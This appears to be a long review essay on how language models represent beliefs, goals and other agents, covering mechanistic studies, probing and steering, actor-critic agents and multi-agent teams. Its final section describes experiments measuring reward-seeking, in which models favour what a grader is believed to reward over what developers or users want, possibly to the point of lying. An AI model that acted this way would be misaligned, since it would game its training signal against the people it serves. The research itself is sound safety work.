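Probes can locate information without explaining how a model produces or uses it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out much of how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks characters' beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

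The model answers the question about Carla in four steps.

1. It marks the order in which things appeared. Bob, the jar and beer each get a marker meaning "first", and Carla, the cup and coffee each get one meaning "second". The markers for characters and objects are in their own tokens' activations in layers 20–34.
2. It binds the three things together by copying the markers for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where they sit beside coffee's own marker. This information is present in layers 33–38.
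3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their markers to the final token. These match the copies stored with "coffee", so an attention head can find that token and retrieve the marker "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, it uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and bring it to the final token.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The model first retrieves the drink's position in the sequence, then uses that position to retrieve the drink itself, much as a library reader finds a book's shelf number in the catalogue and then uses it to find the book.

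The best evidence for this comes from a test with two stories. In the original story, the correct answer was coffee, the second drink. In the other, the researchers swapped the order of the characters and objects and changed the drinks, so the correct answer was tea, the first drink. They then copied the final token's activations from the second story into the model as it processed the original. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", but copying them in layers 34–52 made it answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. Beer was not the right answer to either story, so the activations in those layers must have carried the drink's position rather than its name.

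These steps don't require theory of mind yet. Carla filled the cup herself, so her belief matches the facts, and the same steps could answer "What did Carla put in the cup?" The model needs more than these steps when the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, because Bob should then know about the coffee too.

The model uses another lookback for this. It forms a marker for the relation between Bob and Carla at the sentence that says he can see her. Later tokens use a copy of the marker to retrieve information about Carla, and the model then treats Bob as knowing what she did.

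Prakash and colleagues located this step by copying activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he could not. They tested whether this changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Replacing only the activations for the sentence about who can see whom worked in layers 10–23, and replacing only those for the later tokens worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, the researchers had to replace both, which suggests that the model was matching the two copies of the marker in those layers. The model probably retrieves Carla's own marker, but the researchers could not confirm this with only two characters.

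This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a probe provides, because the researchers predicted the effect of each change, including the surprising answer "beer". But the stories are very simple and explicitly state who can see whom. Each experiment used 80 stories, all with questions the model already answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in the collection of stories that includes Noor's, where the events are more varied.

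### An outdated photograph

Photographs, paintings and memories can differ from reality, just as beliefs can. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026) uses this to test whether a model's method for answering false-belief questions is specific to minds. The test asks what a picture shows after the scene has changed, which involves no mind to reason about. It resembles the photograph task that three-year-olds fail.

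Sahin gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct matched sets of prompts about beliefs and photographs. A group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether the belief or photograph still matched the world. Intervening on these heads changed the model's answers in both kinds of story. A separate group of heads in later layers retrieved the answer. Sahin concludes that the model may solve classic false-belief problems with a general mechanism for detecting when a representation differs from reality. The results also count against the idea that the model has just memorised false-belief stories.

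*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* describes such a mechanism in more detail. Suppose a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." To answer questions about both Anna's belief and reality, it has to keep the two colours apart. The study found that the model stores and selects the colours at different places in the text.

- The activations at the colour words include a "value slot", which holds the colour. A set of directions that the researchers had trained to change answers about Anna's belief worked almost as well on answers about reality, and vice versa. The slot therefore holds a colour without determining whether it is believed or real.
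- The activations at the end of the question include a "router", which selects the belief or the reality. The researchers took router activations from a sentence about a different object in a different colour, and inserted them into a question about the cup. The model switched from red to blue, the colour that Anna believed. It never gave the colour from the other sentence.

The second experiment worked every time in three model families. Deleting the router's directions during an ordinary run of OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to zero, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore relies on the router's directions in normal use.

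The model uses the same slot when it has to infer the belief. In some stories, two people painted the cup different colours, and the only clue to Anna's belief was which painter she saw. Changing which painter she saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases.

A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), extends this to paintings, dreams, films, the past and hypotheticals. The researchers trained a set of directions to control a model's answers about one kind of context, such as hypotheticals ("If things were different, the cup would be green"). The same directions also controlled its answers about beliefs and about yesterday. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect on the original kind of context, average transfer was between 0.71 and 0.89 in three models, and beliefs did not stand out from the other contexts.

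These three models have only about three billion parameters, and other models of that size could not reliably infer a belief from what a character saw. The experiments used beliefs stated in the text, so they show that the models store and select beliefs with the same system they use for paintings and dreams, but not that they infer beliefs the way they infer the contents of a painting.

In *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*, Zhaozhuo Xu and colleagues identified a very small set of weights that affected models' performance on theory-of-mind tests. These weights are closely tied to how a model handles word order and context, as Petrova (2025) explains in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*. That fits the idea of a general mechanism, because damage to these weights could ruin a model's answers about a story involving Sally by disrupting how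 it processes the order of events, without affecting anything specific to minds.

### Does a general mechanism count as theory of mind?

One could argue that a mechanism that treats Sally's belief like an old photograph does not represent her mind. On this view, the model has only a record of where the marble was and a way to select that record when a question mentions Sally, and "belief" is the researcher's label for something the model treats as one more description of the world.

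But a mechanism can represent beliefs even if the model also uses it for other things. People may likewise use the same memory to track a friend's opinions and the contents of a map. If a model's record of Sally's belief changes when she sees something new, and the model uses that record to predict her actions, then the record functions as a belief representation.

The important difference is that Sally acts and a photograph doesn't. She will go to the basket because she wants the marble and believes it is there. An experiment could therefore change a model's record of what Sally believes and test whether its predictions of her actions also change in ways that depend on what she wants. The photograph and painting experiments did not test this.

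Models can attribute a belief correctly and still fail to predict the action that follows from it. In a comparison that Zhu and colleagues report, GPT-3.5 answered 69% of questions about false beliefs correctly but only 19% of questions about what the character would do as a result. GPT-4 scored 98% and 81%. Zhu and colleagues also steered Mistral along the direction they had found with belief questions while it predicted actions. This raised its accuracy for characters with false beliefs from 30% to 40%, which is modest evidence that the same information contributes to both tasks.

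Steele and colleagues provide a reason to test actions separately. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna while red and brown ones go to Ben. Changing one set of directions changed the model's answer about an object's colour but never its answer about who should get the object. Changing another set did alter the recipient. In a second model, Falcon3-3B, changing the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time. So an intervention that changes a model's answers about a character's belief may leave its predictions about that character unchanged.

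### Desires and intentions

In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) looked for desires and intentions as well as beliefs. In some of their transcripts, two people negotiate how to divide food, water and firewood, and each person has a high, medium or low desire for each item. In an example from the paper, a model correctly identifies that the other side wants firewood, but offers water when told only to negotiate.

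Li and colleagues had one copy of a model read the transcript, then transferred its activations from a chosen layer into a second copy and asked the second copy what each person believed, wanted or intended. A good answer would show that the activations contained enough information to work this out. The table gives results for one of the two negotiators with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Layer | Beliefs | Desires | Intentions |
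|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 37% | 13% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 14% |
| 10 | 12% | 22% | 6% |
| 24 | 9% | 2% | 5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model encodes mental states mainly in its early layers. It seems more likely that the copy that answered the questions read the transcript from those layers' activations, which still closely resemble the text, and inferred the negotiators' desires itself. Layer 0 gave almost as good results as layer 2, although the model had hardly begun to process the text at that point. Researchers usually keep probes simple so that the probe can't work out the answer itself, but here the probe was a complete language model. The low scores for later layers are also ambiguous, because those layers may have encoded the information in a form that the other copy could not use.

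The researchers then trained added weights in the early layers of the reading copy so that the other copy's answers would match the correct beliefs, desires and intentions. Accuracy on the same negotiator's desires at layer 24 rose from 2% to 51%. When the other copy used the new activations to write negotiation replies, human judges scored the replies' reasoning about mental states at 0.485 out of 1, compared with 0.165 for the ordinary model.

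The copy that wrote the replies had not been retrained, so the improvement must have come through the activations it received. This suggests that a language model can act on information about goals when its activations contain that information. But the training may have added the information, so the result is weak evidence of what the original model represents. Training could also have improved the activations in other ways that help with negotiation.

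### What a chatbot encodes about its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, studied what a chat version of Llama 2 encodes about its user. They trained linear probes to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations. A panel beside the chat showed the current estimates. The user could also change an estimate, which shifted the model's activations and altered its replies.

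These shifts are interventions, so the study provides evidence that a user model can influence a chatbot's behaviour. The evidence about real users is weaker because the probes were trained on conversations that language models wrote while playing users with known attributes. An invented teenager may sound more stereotypical than most real teenagers.

All four attributes are traits, so the study does not show that the chatbot represents what a user is trying to achieve. The negotiation transcripts come closer to showing this, but the people in them were talking to each other, not to the model. Goals are also harder to test for than traits because users often state their goals. A probe that seems to detect that someone wants a cheap flight may only be detecting the word "cheap".

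In a better experiment, two users would make the same request for different reasons. For example, both might ask for a flight to Rome after one had worried about money and the other had mentioned a wedding on Saturday morning. If a probe could distinguish the two users from the chatbot's activations, and shifting those activations changed which flight the chatbot recommended, then the chatbot would be representing the user's goal and using that representation. The researchers would need to vary the wording and the reasons enough that the probe could not rely on a few telltale words.

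### Why probing and steering can come apart

The direction in a model's activations that best reveals a goal can differ from the direction that best changes it, even in a very simple case. So if researchers find a direction with a probe, shift the activations along it, and see no effect, they cannot conclude that the model does not use the information.

Suppose two activations, x and y, tend to be higher when a character wants a pear than when she wants an apple. The average difference is 2 for x and 1 for y, but x also varies more for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 16 compared with 1 for y. If these variations are independent, the best linear probe weights each activation by its average difference divided by its variance. That gives 2/16 = 0.125 for x and 1/1 = 1 for y, so the probe gives y eight times the weight of x.

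Suppose the model's later layers use only x. A shift along the probe's direction moves x about a seventh as far as a shift of the same size along the average difference, (2, 1). The researcher would see an accurate probe but a weak effect on behaviour, even though the model uses information about what the character wants.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three current open models, each from a different family. They compared a range of directions given by

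w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the average difference between activations with and without some property, Σ describes how the activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w takes full account of this variation, as the probe in the example does. When λ is very large, w is the average difference. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted the size of each shift so that all of them had the same effect on the model's predictions for unrelated text.

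They did this for truthfulness and for whether a review was positive. In all six combinations of model and property, the best direction for steering was closer to the average difference than the best direction for probing. The same held in 59 of 60 combinations when they repeated the test at different layers. Neither property is a belief or a goal, but the difference between steering and probing directions could explain why the probe's direction for Noor's belief had no effect on Mistral, and why Bortoletto and colleagues got better results with an average difference.

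Steering with the average difference doesn't always work either. When Steele and colleagues used an average difference to change which colour a model gave, it worked 48% of the time, within the range of 16% to 58% for random directions. Yet directions they trained specifically to control the answer worked almost every time. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use some information. Success with trained directions needs checking too, because training might find a way to change the answer that the model doesn't normally use. Deleting the directions during an ordinary run, as in the experiment on OLMo-2-7B, is a good check.

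Accurate probes can also mislead in the other direction. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports that, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on the activations at a colour word could tell perfectly whether the colour was the one Anna believed or the real one. But the slot that controls the answer at that word works the same way for both, and the model selects between them later, when it reaches the end of the question. The probe's accuracy could therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that the model keeps belief and reality apart at the colour word.

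## Actors, critics and teams: components inside one system

The partners, characters and users in earlier experiments were all outside the network that might model them. Two parts of one system could also model each other. The clearest case is the actor and critic in many reinforcement learning agents, because designers give them different jobs and know exactly how they are connected.

### How a critic trains an actor

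In each situation s, the critic outputs V(s), its estimate of the total future reward if the actor, which is the agent's policy, carries on behaving as it does now. A simple version of the training repeats these steps:

1. The actor chooses an action in situation s.
2. The environment returns a reward r and a new situation s′.
3. The training algorithm compares the outcome with the critic's estimate by computing δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where γ is the discount on later rewards.
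4. If δ is positive, the algorithm changes the actor's weights to make that action more likely. If δ is negative, it makes the action less likely.
5. The algorithm moves the critic's estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′).

δ is called the temporal-difference error. Suppose the critic's estimate for the current situation is 5, the actor turns left and gets no immediate reward, and the critic's estimate for the new situation is 7. With γ at 0.9, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 7 − 5 = 1.3, so turning left went better than expected. If the actor had been equally likely to turn left or right, one update with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the probability of turning left from 0.50 to about 0.53.

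The critic contributed only the number 1.3 to this update. Any other critic that produced the same number would have changed the actor in the same way. Like the reward, this number affects the actor only by changing its weights. So the actor can improve without any information about how the critic works, and if the two networks are separate, deleting the critic after training won't make the actor play any worse.

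An actor can look as if it understands its critic when it doesn't. Suppose the critic overestimates the value of red rooms. Entering a red room will then produce a positive δ until the critic's estimate improves, and the actor will learn to seek out red rooms. The updates alone explain this behaviour, though an observer might conclude that the actor was exploiting a weakness in the critic.

The critic is more likely to encode something about the actor, because its estimates depend on what the actor will do. For example, it should give a low estimate for standing on a ledge if the actor is clumsy. But a low estimate doesn't distinguish an actor that tries to stay on the ledge and fails from one that prefers to jump.

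### What the two parts encode

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what information the actor's and critic's activations carry. They trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with many levels each, using PPO, a common actor–critic method. In some agents the actor and critic shared their early layers, and in others they were separate networks. The table compares the amount of information in each separate network with the amount in the shared layers.

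| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments were successive | −96% | +324% |

The actor and critic specialise because they need different information. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only needs information about whether to accept or reject the current part, while the critic needs the number of parts left, because that determines how much reward is still to come. The critic also carried less information about which action the actor had just taken when the two had separate networks than when they shared one.

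The 37% rise in the actor's information about future reward is puzzling because nothing trained the separate actor to predict reward, and its only connection to the critic was through the estimates used in its updates. Garcin and colleagues considered whether the actor had become better at extracting this information from what it saw, or whether the critic's influence had led it into situations where more of the information was available. The fraction of the available information that the actor extracted did not change significantly, which favours the second explanation.

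Giving the critic an additional training objective often changed the actor's activations in the same direction, though by less. This correlation seems to come mostly from the data the agent collects, but a researcher who looked only at the actor might take it as a sign that the actor was modelling the critic.

### Neurons that predict success

A language model answers questions without a separate critic, but part of it might do a similar job. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for such a part. They treated a correct final answer as a reward of 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will go on to get the answer right.

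Xu and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to predict this value from the activations in one layer of the model. Then they removed the network's inputs, starting with those with the least weight, and its accuracy hardly fell even when less than 1% were left. They call the remaining activations "value neurons", after neurons in the brain that respond to how valuable something is.

The predictions were only moderately good. When a problem the model would solve was compared with one it would fail, the estimate made before the model began its answer was higher for the first problem about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of problems. Guessing would give 50%, and question length alone gave 62%. Estimates made at the end of the answer mostly scored above 80%.

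Xu and colleagues also looked for "dopamine neurons", which would encode the temporal-difference error. They split solutions into paragraphs and estimated the chance of success after each one by having the model finish the solution several times from that point. They then trained a second probe to predict large changes in this estimate, and again a small set of activations was enough. One of these activations, in a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. When the model wrote four candidates for each next paragraph and the probe chose among them, average accuracy over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

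To test whether the value neurons matter, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. They tested other tasks in only one layer, where accuracy also fell on two more sets of reasoning problems but barely changed on factual questions.

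This is good evidence that the model needs these neurons for reasoning, but weaker evidence that it uses them as an estimate of reward. A long solution can fail at any step, so almost any serious damage to the model should hurt long solutions more than one-line factual answers. Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and note that some value neurons may just have unusually large activations, although zeroing several known kinds of outlier did much less harm. A more informative test would be to raise or lower the estimate halfway through a solution and see whether that changes how readily the model abandons its approach.

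### Why predicted reward is not yet a goal

A model can estimate its reward perfectly without representing what the reward is for. Suppose one grader rewards short programs and another rewards fast ones, and the model has a 70% chance of satisfying either. Its value estimate is 0.7 in both cases. If the next problem is harder, the estimate falls even though the grader's goal hasn't changed. To represent that goal, the model would need information about which programs the grader would score higher, including programs the model isn't about to write.

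The value neurons might track a general sense of how well a solution is going, rather than knowledge of a particular grader. These experiments rewarded correct answers, so an estimate of reward is also an estimate of being right. Xu and colleagues found many of the same neurons in the base model, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for correct answers, which fits the general sense better than knowledge of a grader.

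A component that predicted many different verdicts from another component would carry more information about what that other component responds to. Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes that the human brain has components like this. According to Asterisk's account of his theory, the brain has a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and builds a picture of the world. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution has largely hardwired it. It supplies rewards and innate reactions but has no concepts such as "colleague", yet people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire.

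Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains perhaps hundreds or thousands of "Thought Assessors". Each learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal to laugh or flee, and so connects that signal to learned concepts. For example, babies laugh when tickled, which combines slight danger with basic safety. An assessor that learns to predict laughter could later respond to a joke.

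The details of the theory are far from established. Some suggestive evidence comes from fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron sending signals to different parts of their learning centre. If Byrnes is right, one part of the brain continually predicts the evaluations made by another, much like a critic with many outputs. But an assessor can predict laughter without containing any information about what laughter is for. If the steering subsystem suddenly began to reward different things, the assessors would keep making their old predictions until experience corrected them.

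### Subagents with conflicting goals

More speculatively, training could produce "subagents", parts of a network that each pursue their own goal and sometimes conflict. Nobody designs these parts, so the argument for them depends on whether training would favour them.

An animal that spots a predator may not yet be able to tell how fast it is. If time is short, the animal does better to plan a fight and an escape at the same time, then choose once the predator's speed is clear. If each plan needs its own complicated machinery, selection might produce two planners and a switch between them. Training might also find several small circuits more easily than one large one, which would favour separate circuits for goals that matter at different times, such as finding food and hiding.

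Subagents could also develop from a network's models of other agents. The most compact way for a network to predict several competing agents may be to store their goals and simulate how they interact. If the network's own choices then draw on those simulations, it could start to behave like a group of agents with different goals. This route is the most relevant here because the subagents would start out as representations of other agents' goals.

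These arguments depend on conditions that may not hold. If fighting and fleeing require mostly the same computation, or there is time to plan twice, one planner that accepts different goals uses fewer resources than two. Conflicting preferences are also weak evidence of subagents. The same holiday can seem attractive when someone thinks about the beach and unattractive when they think about the flight, and calling each thought an agent adds little. Subagents also would not need to model each other. A switch that responds to the predator's speed works even if the fight planner contains no information about the escape planner.

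*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) models a network's output as a weighted combination of the outputs that several subagents would prefer. One theorem shows that strengthening a helpful persona, "Luigi", also strengthens an opposed one, "Waluigi", if the combined output has to stay nearly the same. Suppose each unit of weight on Luigi raises the log odds of a kind reply by 2, and each unit on Waluigi lowers them by 1. Adding 0.5 to Luigi's weight then raises the log odds by 1. If they may rise by only 0.2, and no other weight changes, Waluigi's weight must go up by at least 0.8.

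The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that the output barely changes, but developers who train a model to be kinder usually want its output to change. It also assumes that the subagents exist, and it doesn't require any of them to have information about the others.

The written reasoning of language models can look like an argument between several people. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, used a language model to classify other models' reasoning on 8,262 problems. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely to pose and answer questions than that of DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same training in reasoning. It was also 21 points more likely to shift perspective. In another experiment, small models' reasoning became more conversational when training rewarded them only for accuracy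 and correct formatting.

These "voices" differ in personality and expertise, but they are all working on the same problem. When one part of R1's text proposes a word and the next objects that it isn't a word, both steps serve the same goal of writing a good sentence. The study provides evidence that simulated disagreement helps models reason, but not that models contain parts with goals of their own. There is still no direct evidence that one subagent inside a trained network represents the goals of another. To test for this, researchers would have to find two such parts, change one part's goal, and see whether the other adjusts.

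### Adding theory of mind to teams of language models

In a team of language models, the components are easy to identify because each model has its own inputs and outputs. A model's goal is often written in its instructions, and the models can also send each other messages describing their goals.

The simplest way to add theory of mind to a model is to ask it to predict what others will do. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had teams of three models deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. In some runs, each model also had to write down what it expected its teammates to do. Writing these predictions helped Llama 3.1 8B, while GPT-4o did well with or without them. But weaker models often predicted their teammates wrongly and then coordinated badly. The models were fairly old, and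 they had few goals to infer because each one's role was fixed and known to the others.

*ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with training, using pairs of Qwen3-8B models in Overcooked, the cooking game from the partner-modelling experiments.

1. During training, the partner writes out its reasoning about what to do next.
2. The researchers compress this reasoning into ten vectors, taken from the partner's activations at points spread through the text.
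3. The agent, which can't see the reasoning, learns to produce ten vectors that match.
4. During play, the agent produces its own ten vectors before it starts to reason, and they influence what it writes and does.

The training rewarded only the match between the vectors, and not success in the game. The table gives average scores over three kitchens.

| What the agent had | Score |
|---|---|
| No help | 94.7 |
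| A prompt to consider its partner | 96.4 |
| Training to describe its partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| Training to predict its partner's reasoning as vectors | 106.7 |
| Its partner's actual next action and intention | 117.7 |

An agent that knew its partner's intentions gained 23.0 points, so it could use that information to do better. Prompting gained only 1.7 points, which suggests that the hard part, as in the persuasion and hide-and-seek games, was obtaining the information. Training with vectors closed about half the gap. Sivakumaran and colleagues suggest that vectors work better than words because they can represent several guesses about the partner at once, whereas a written description tends to give only one.

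The benefit carried over to partners the agent had not trained with, so the agent had learned more than how to predict a copy of itself. The trained agent scored 17.3 points more than the untrained one when each played with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model.

Sivakumaran and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned about its partner's goals. They stopped games partway through and asked which of six subtasks the partner was pursuing. The trained agent was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the untrained one. A rival method scored 60.3%, and 300 questions are too few to tell whether it was really worse than the trained agent. A subtask such as fetching a dish is a goal only in a narrow sense, since both agents always shared the larger goal of delivering soup.

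In another test, the researchers took vectors from a partner's reasoning and measured how well they predicted that reasoning. Vectors from a partner trying to sabotage the game predicted an ordinary partner's reasoning less well than the ordinary partner's own vectors did, so the vectors can reflect a change of goal. But these vectors came from the partner's own context, so the test doesn't show that the agent could detect sabotage from outside that context. A stronger test would replace the agent's vectors during play with ones that represent a different subtask, and check whether the agent adjusts its actions to accommodate a partner doing that subtask.

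### Matching how deeply partners reason

Teammates that model each other can interfere with each other. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built agents from Llama-3.3-70B that reason to a fixed depth. As in an interactive POMDP, a level-0 agent does not model its partner's reasoning, and each higher-level agent assumes that its partner is one level below it.

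In one game, two agents play 15 rounds. In each round, both choose A or B, seeing only their partner's last choice, and score 5 points if their choices differ. Suppose both have just chosen A. Two level-0 agents both switch to B, then both switch back, and never score. Two level-1 agents each expect the other to switch, so both stay with A and also never score. When a level-0 agent plays with a level-1 agent, the level-0 agent switches and the level-1 agent stays, so they score in every round. Mu and colleagues therefore call two agents aligned when their levels differ by exactly one.

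They also timed the agents in a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen, with a limit of 100 steps.

| Levels of the two agents | Points, out of 75 | Steps in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 95–99 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 49–51 |

Deeper reasoning about a partner may not help, and can even hurt, if it rests on a wrong assumption about how the partner reasons. Mu and colleagues then built an adaptive agent that predicts what a partner at each level of reasoning would do and follows whichever prediction has been right most often. It scored 70 or 75 points with every fixed partner. Two of these agents together scored 0, because they kept switching predictions at the same time. A version that chose among the predictions partly at random averaged 68 points with a copy of itself.

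The two-option game exaggerates the importance of theory of mind. Level-0 and level-2 agents behave identically in it, since both switch after a failure, so the game compares a habit of switching with a habit of staying. Two agents that kept their choices after a success and flipped a coin after each failure would average about 70 points without modelling each other. When Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the models' choices more random, mismatched pairs averaged 41 to 66 points and matched pairs 47 to 74.

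The Overcooked result is harder to dismiss, because the agents have many more actions to choose from and matched pairs still took about half as long. But in all these games the two agents had the same goal and could assume so. The adaptive agent had to estimate how its partner reasoned, not its partner's goal.

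## Experiments that change what a model believes its grader wants

A trained model, unlike the agents in the cooking games, cannot assume that everyone it deals with wants the same thing. Its grader may reward something that the model's developers and users do not want. Experiments published in 2026 tested whose wishes a model follows when it believes those wishes conflict.

A reward-seeker behaves just like a model that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In the coin game, researchers might have corrected the agent by moving the coin during training, but this kind of change may not correct a reward-seeker. If the grader starts to reward something else, a reward-seeker that notices will switch to doing that and score well again, so training has nothing to penalise.

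If both models came to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the developers want honesty, only the reward-seeker would have a reason to start lying. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore measure reward-seeking by how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

### Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt

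The easiest way to change what a model believes its grader wants is to tell it in the prompt. In simple programming tasks, Højmark and colleagues told the model that the grader preferred one coding style while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another, then swapped the preferences and measured how much the model's style changed.

Models usually shifted towards the style that the prompt said the grader preferred, but the size of the shift was unstable. When the user's message said that the grader and users wanted different styles, GPT-5.5 used a style 40 percentage points more often if the grader wanted it than if users did. Adding an odd label containing the words "subtle bug" to the start of the message changed the difference to −5 points. A model that reads about such a conflict may infer that it is being tested and do whatever it predicts the tester wants. In one case, GPT-5.5 raised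 the possibility that the stated preference was a test of whether it would put a good grade above OpenAI's wishes.

The researchers expected reward-seeking to rise during training, and they also fault this method for not showing that rise. This is a weaker objection, because it judges a measurement by whether it gives the expected answer.

### Teaching the belief with invented documents

Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model further on invented documents written as if some claim were true. The model learns the claim much as it learned other facts from text, so the prompt does not have to mention it. They used a contrastive version of this method.

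1. The researchers describe an imaginary world in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to programs that use double quotation marks.
2. A language model expands this description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
3. They prepare a matching set in which OpenAI's leadership wants single quotation marks, and train copy A of the model on both sets.
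4. They train copy B on documents that swap the two preferences.
5. They give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses double quotation marks.

One document is a script for a video in which an engineer reviews a colleague's code and explains that the graders reward a compact way of building lists. Another is a transcript of a company meeting about Sam Altman's insistence on double quotation marks. Besides the grader and the leadership, the experiments included users and, as a control, fictional European laws on coding style.

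The documents describe what each party wants but never how AI models behave. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic trained models on documents that described its model Claude as driven to maximize reward. A model trained on those documents could imitate the description, whereas a model that learns only what graders like has to work out for itself how to respond.

### Belief transfer

At first, the researchers taught each model the preference of just one party. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then taught it from documents that EU law required a certain way of building lists. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, and adopted that style. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. Because of it, the model changed its style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the researchers could not tell from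 the change whom it was trying to please.

Belief transfer need not be an error, since a model that only wants to help users could reasonably guess that users like what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the documents might simply bring a style to mind. The contrastive design addresses the first problem by setting what the grader wants against what the other party wants, and the second by having both copies of the model read about both styles.

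*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related experiment. According to Højmark and colleagues, it used synthetic documents to teach models what reward models score highly, and the models then behaved accordingly. This shows that a model can act on a description of what a grader rewards. The contrastive design also measures how far a model will do so when someone else wants the opposite.

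### Measuring the gap

Let R_A be the fraction of programs from copy A that use double quotation marks, and R_B the fraction from copy B. The contrastive gap is

Δ = logit(R_A) − logit(R_B), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds, so the gap is a difference in log odds. A positive gap means the model favors what the grader prefers, and a gap of zero means swapping the preferences made no difference.

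Suppose each copy writes 300 programs, and double quotation marks appear in 270 of copy A's and 150 of copy B's. The researchers add one to each count and two to each total, which avoids infinite values when a style appears always or never. This gives

R_A = 271/302, or about 0.90, and R_B = 151/302 = 0.50,

Δ = log(271/31) − log(151/151) = 2.17 − 0 = 2.17.

Copy A's odds of using double quotation marks are nearly nine times copy B's. The shorter account uses the difference between the rates, here 40 percentage points. Log odds are more useful when a style is already very common or very rare, because the rate is then close to its limit. A rise from 90% to 99% is only nine points, but it multiplies the odds by 11.

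### Models with known preferences

To check that the gap reflects whom a model is trying to please, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they placed the model in a workspace with conflicting requests, told it to follow one party, and kept the runs in which it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those runs so that pleasing this party appeared to be the model's own goal, and trained the model on the rewritten runs.

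On short Python tasks, each version followed the preferences of the party it had learned to please. For example, the grader-pleasing version built lists in the compact style 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted that and users did not than when the preferences were reversed. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version followed the grader's preferences slightly more than users' preferences, but it favoured the grader less than the original model had, so training had still moved it towards users.

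The method can therefore detect a strong preference that researchers have deliberately trained. This is a fairly easy test, because these models had practised choosing between the same parties. Preferences that develop as a side effect of reinforcement learning may be less clear-cut. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the same team, notes that each of these models provides only a yes-or-no check. It suggests building models whose preferences vary by known amounts, to test whether the measured gap varies with them.

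### How the gap changed as o3 trained

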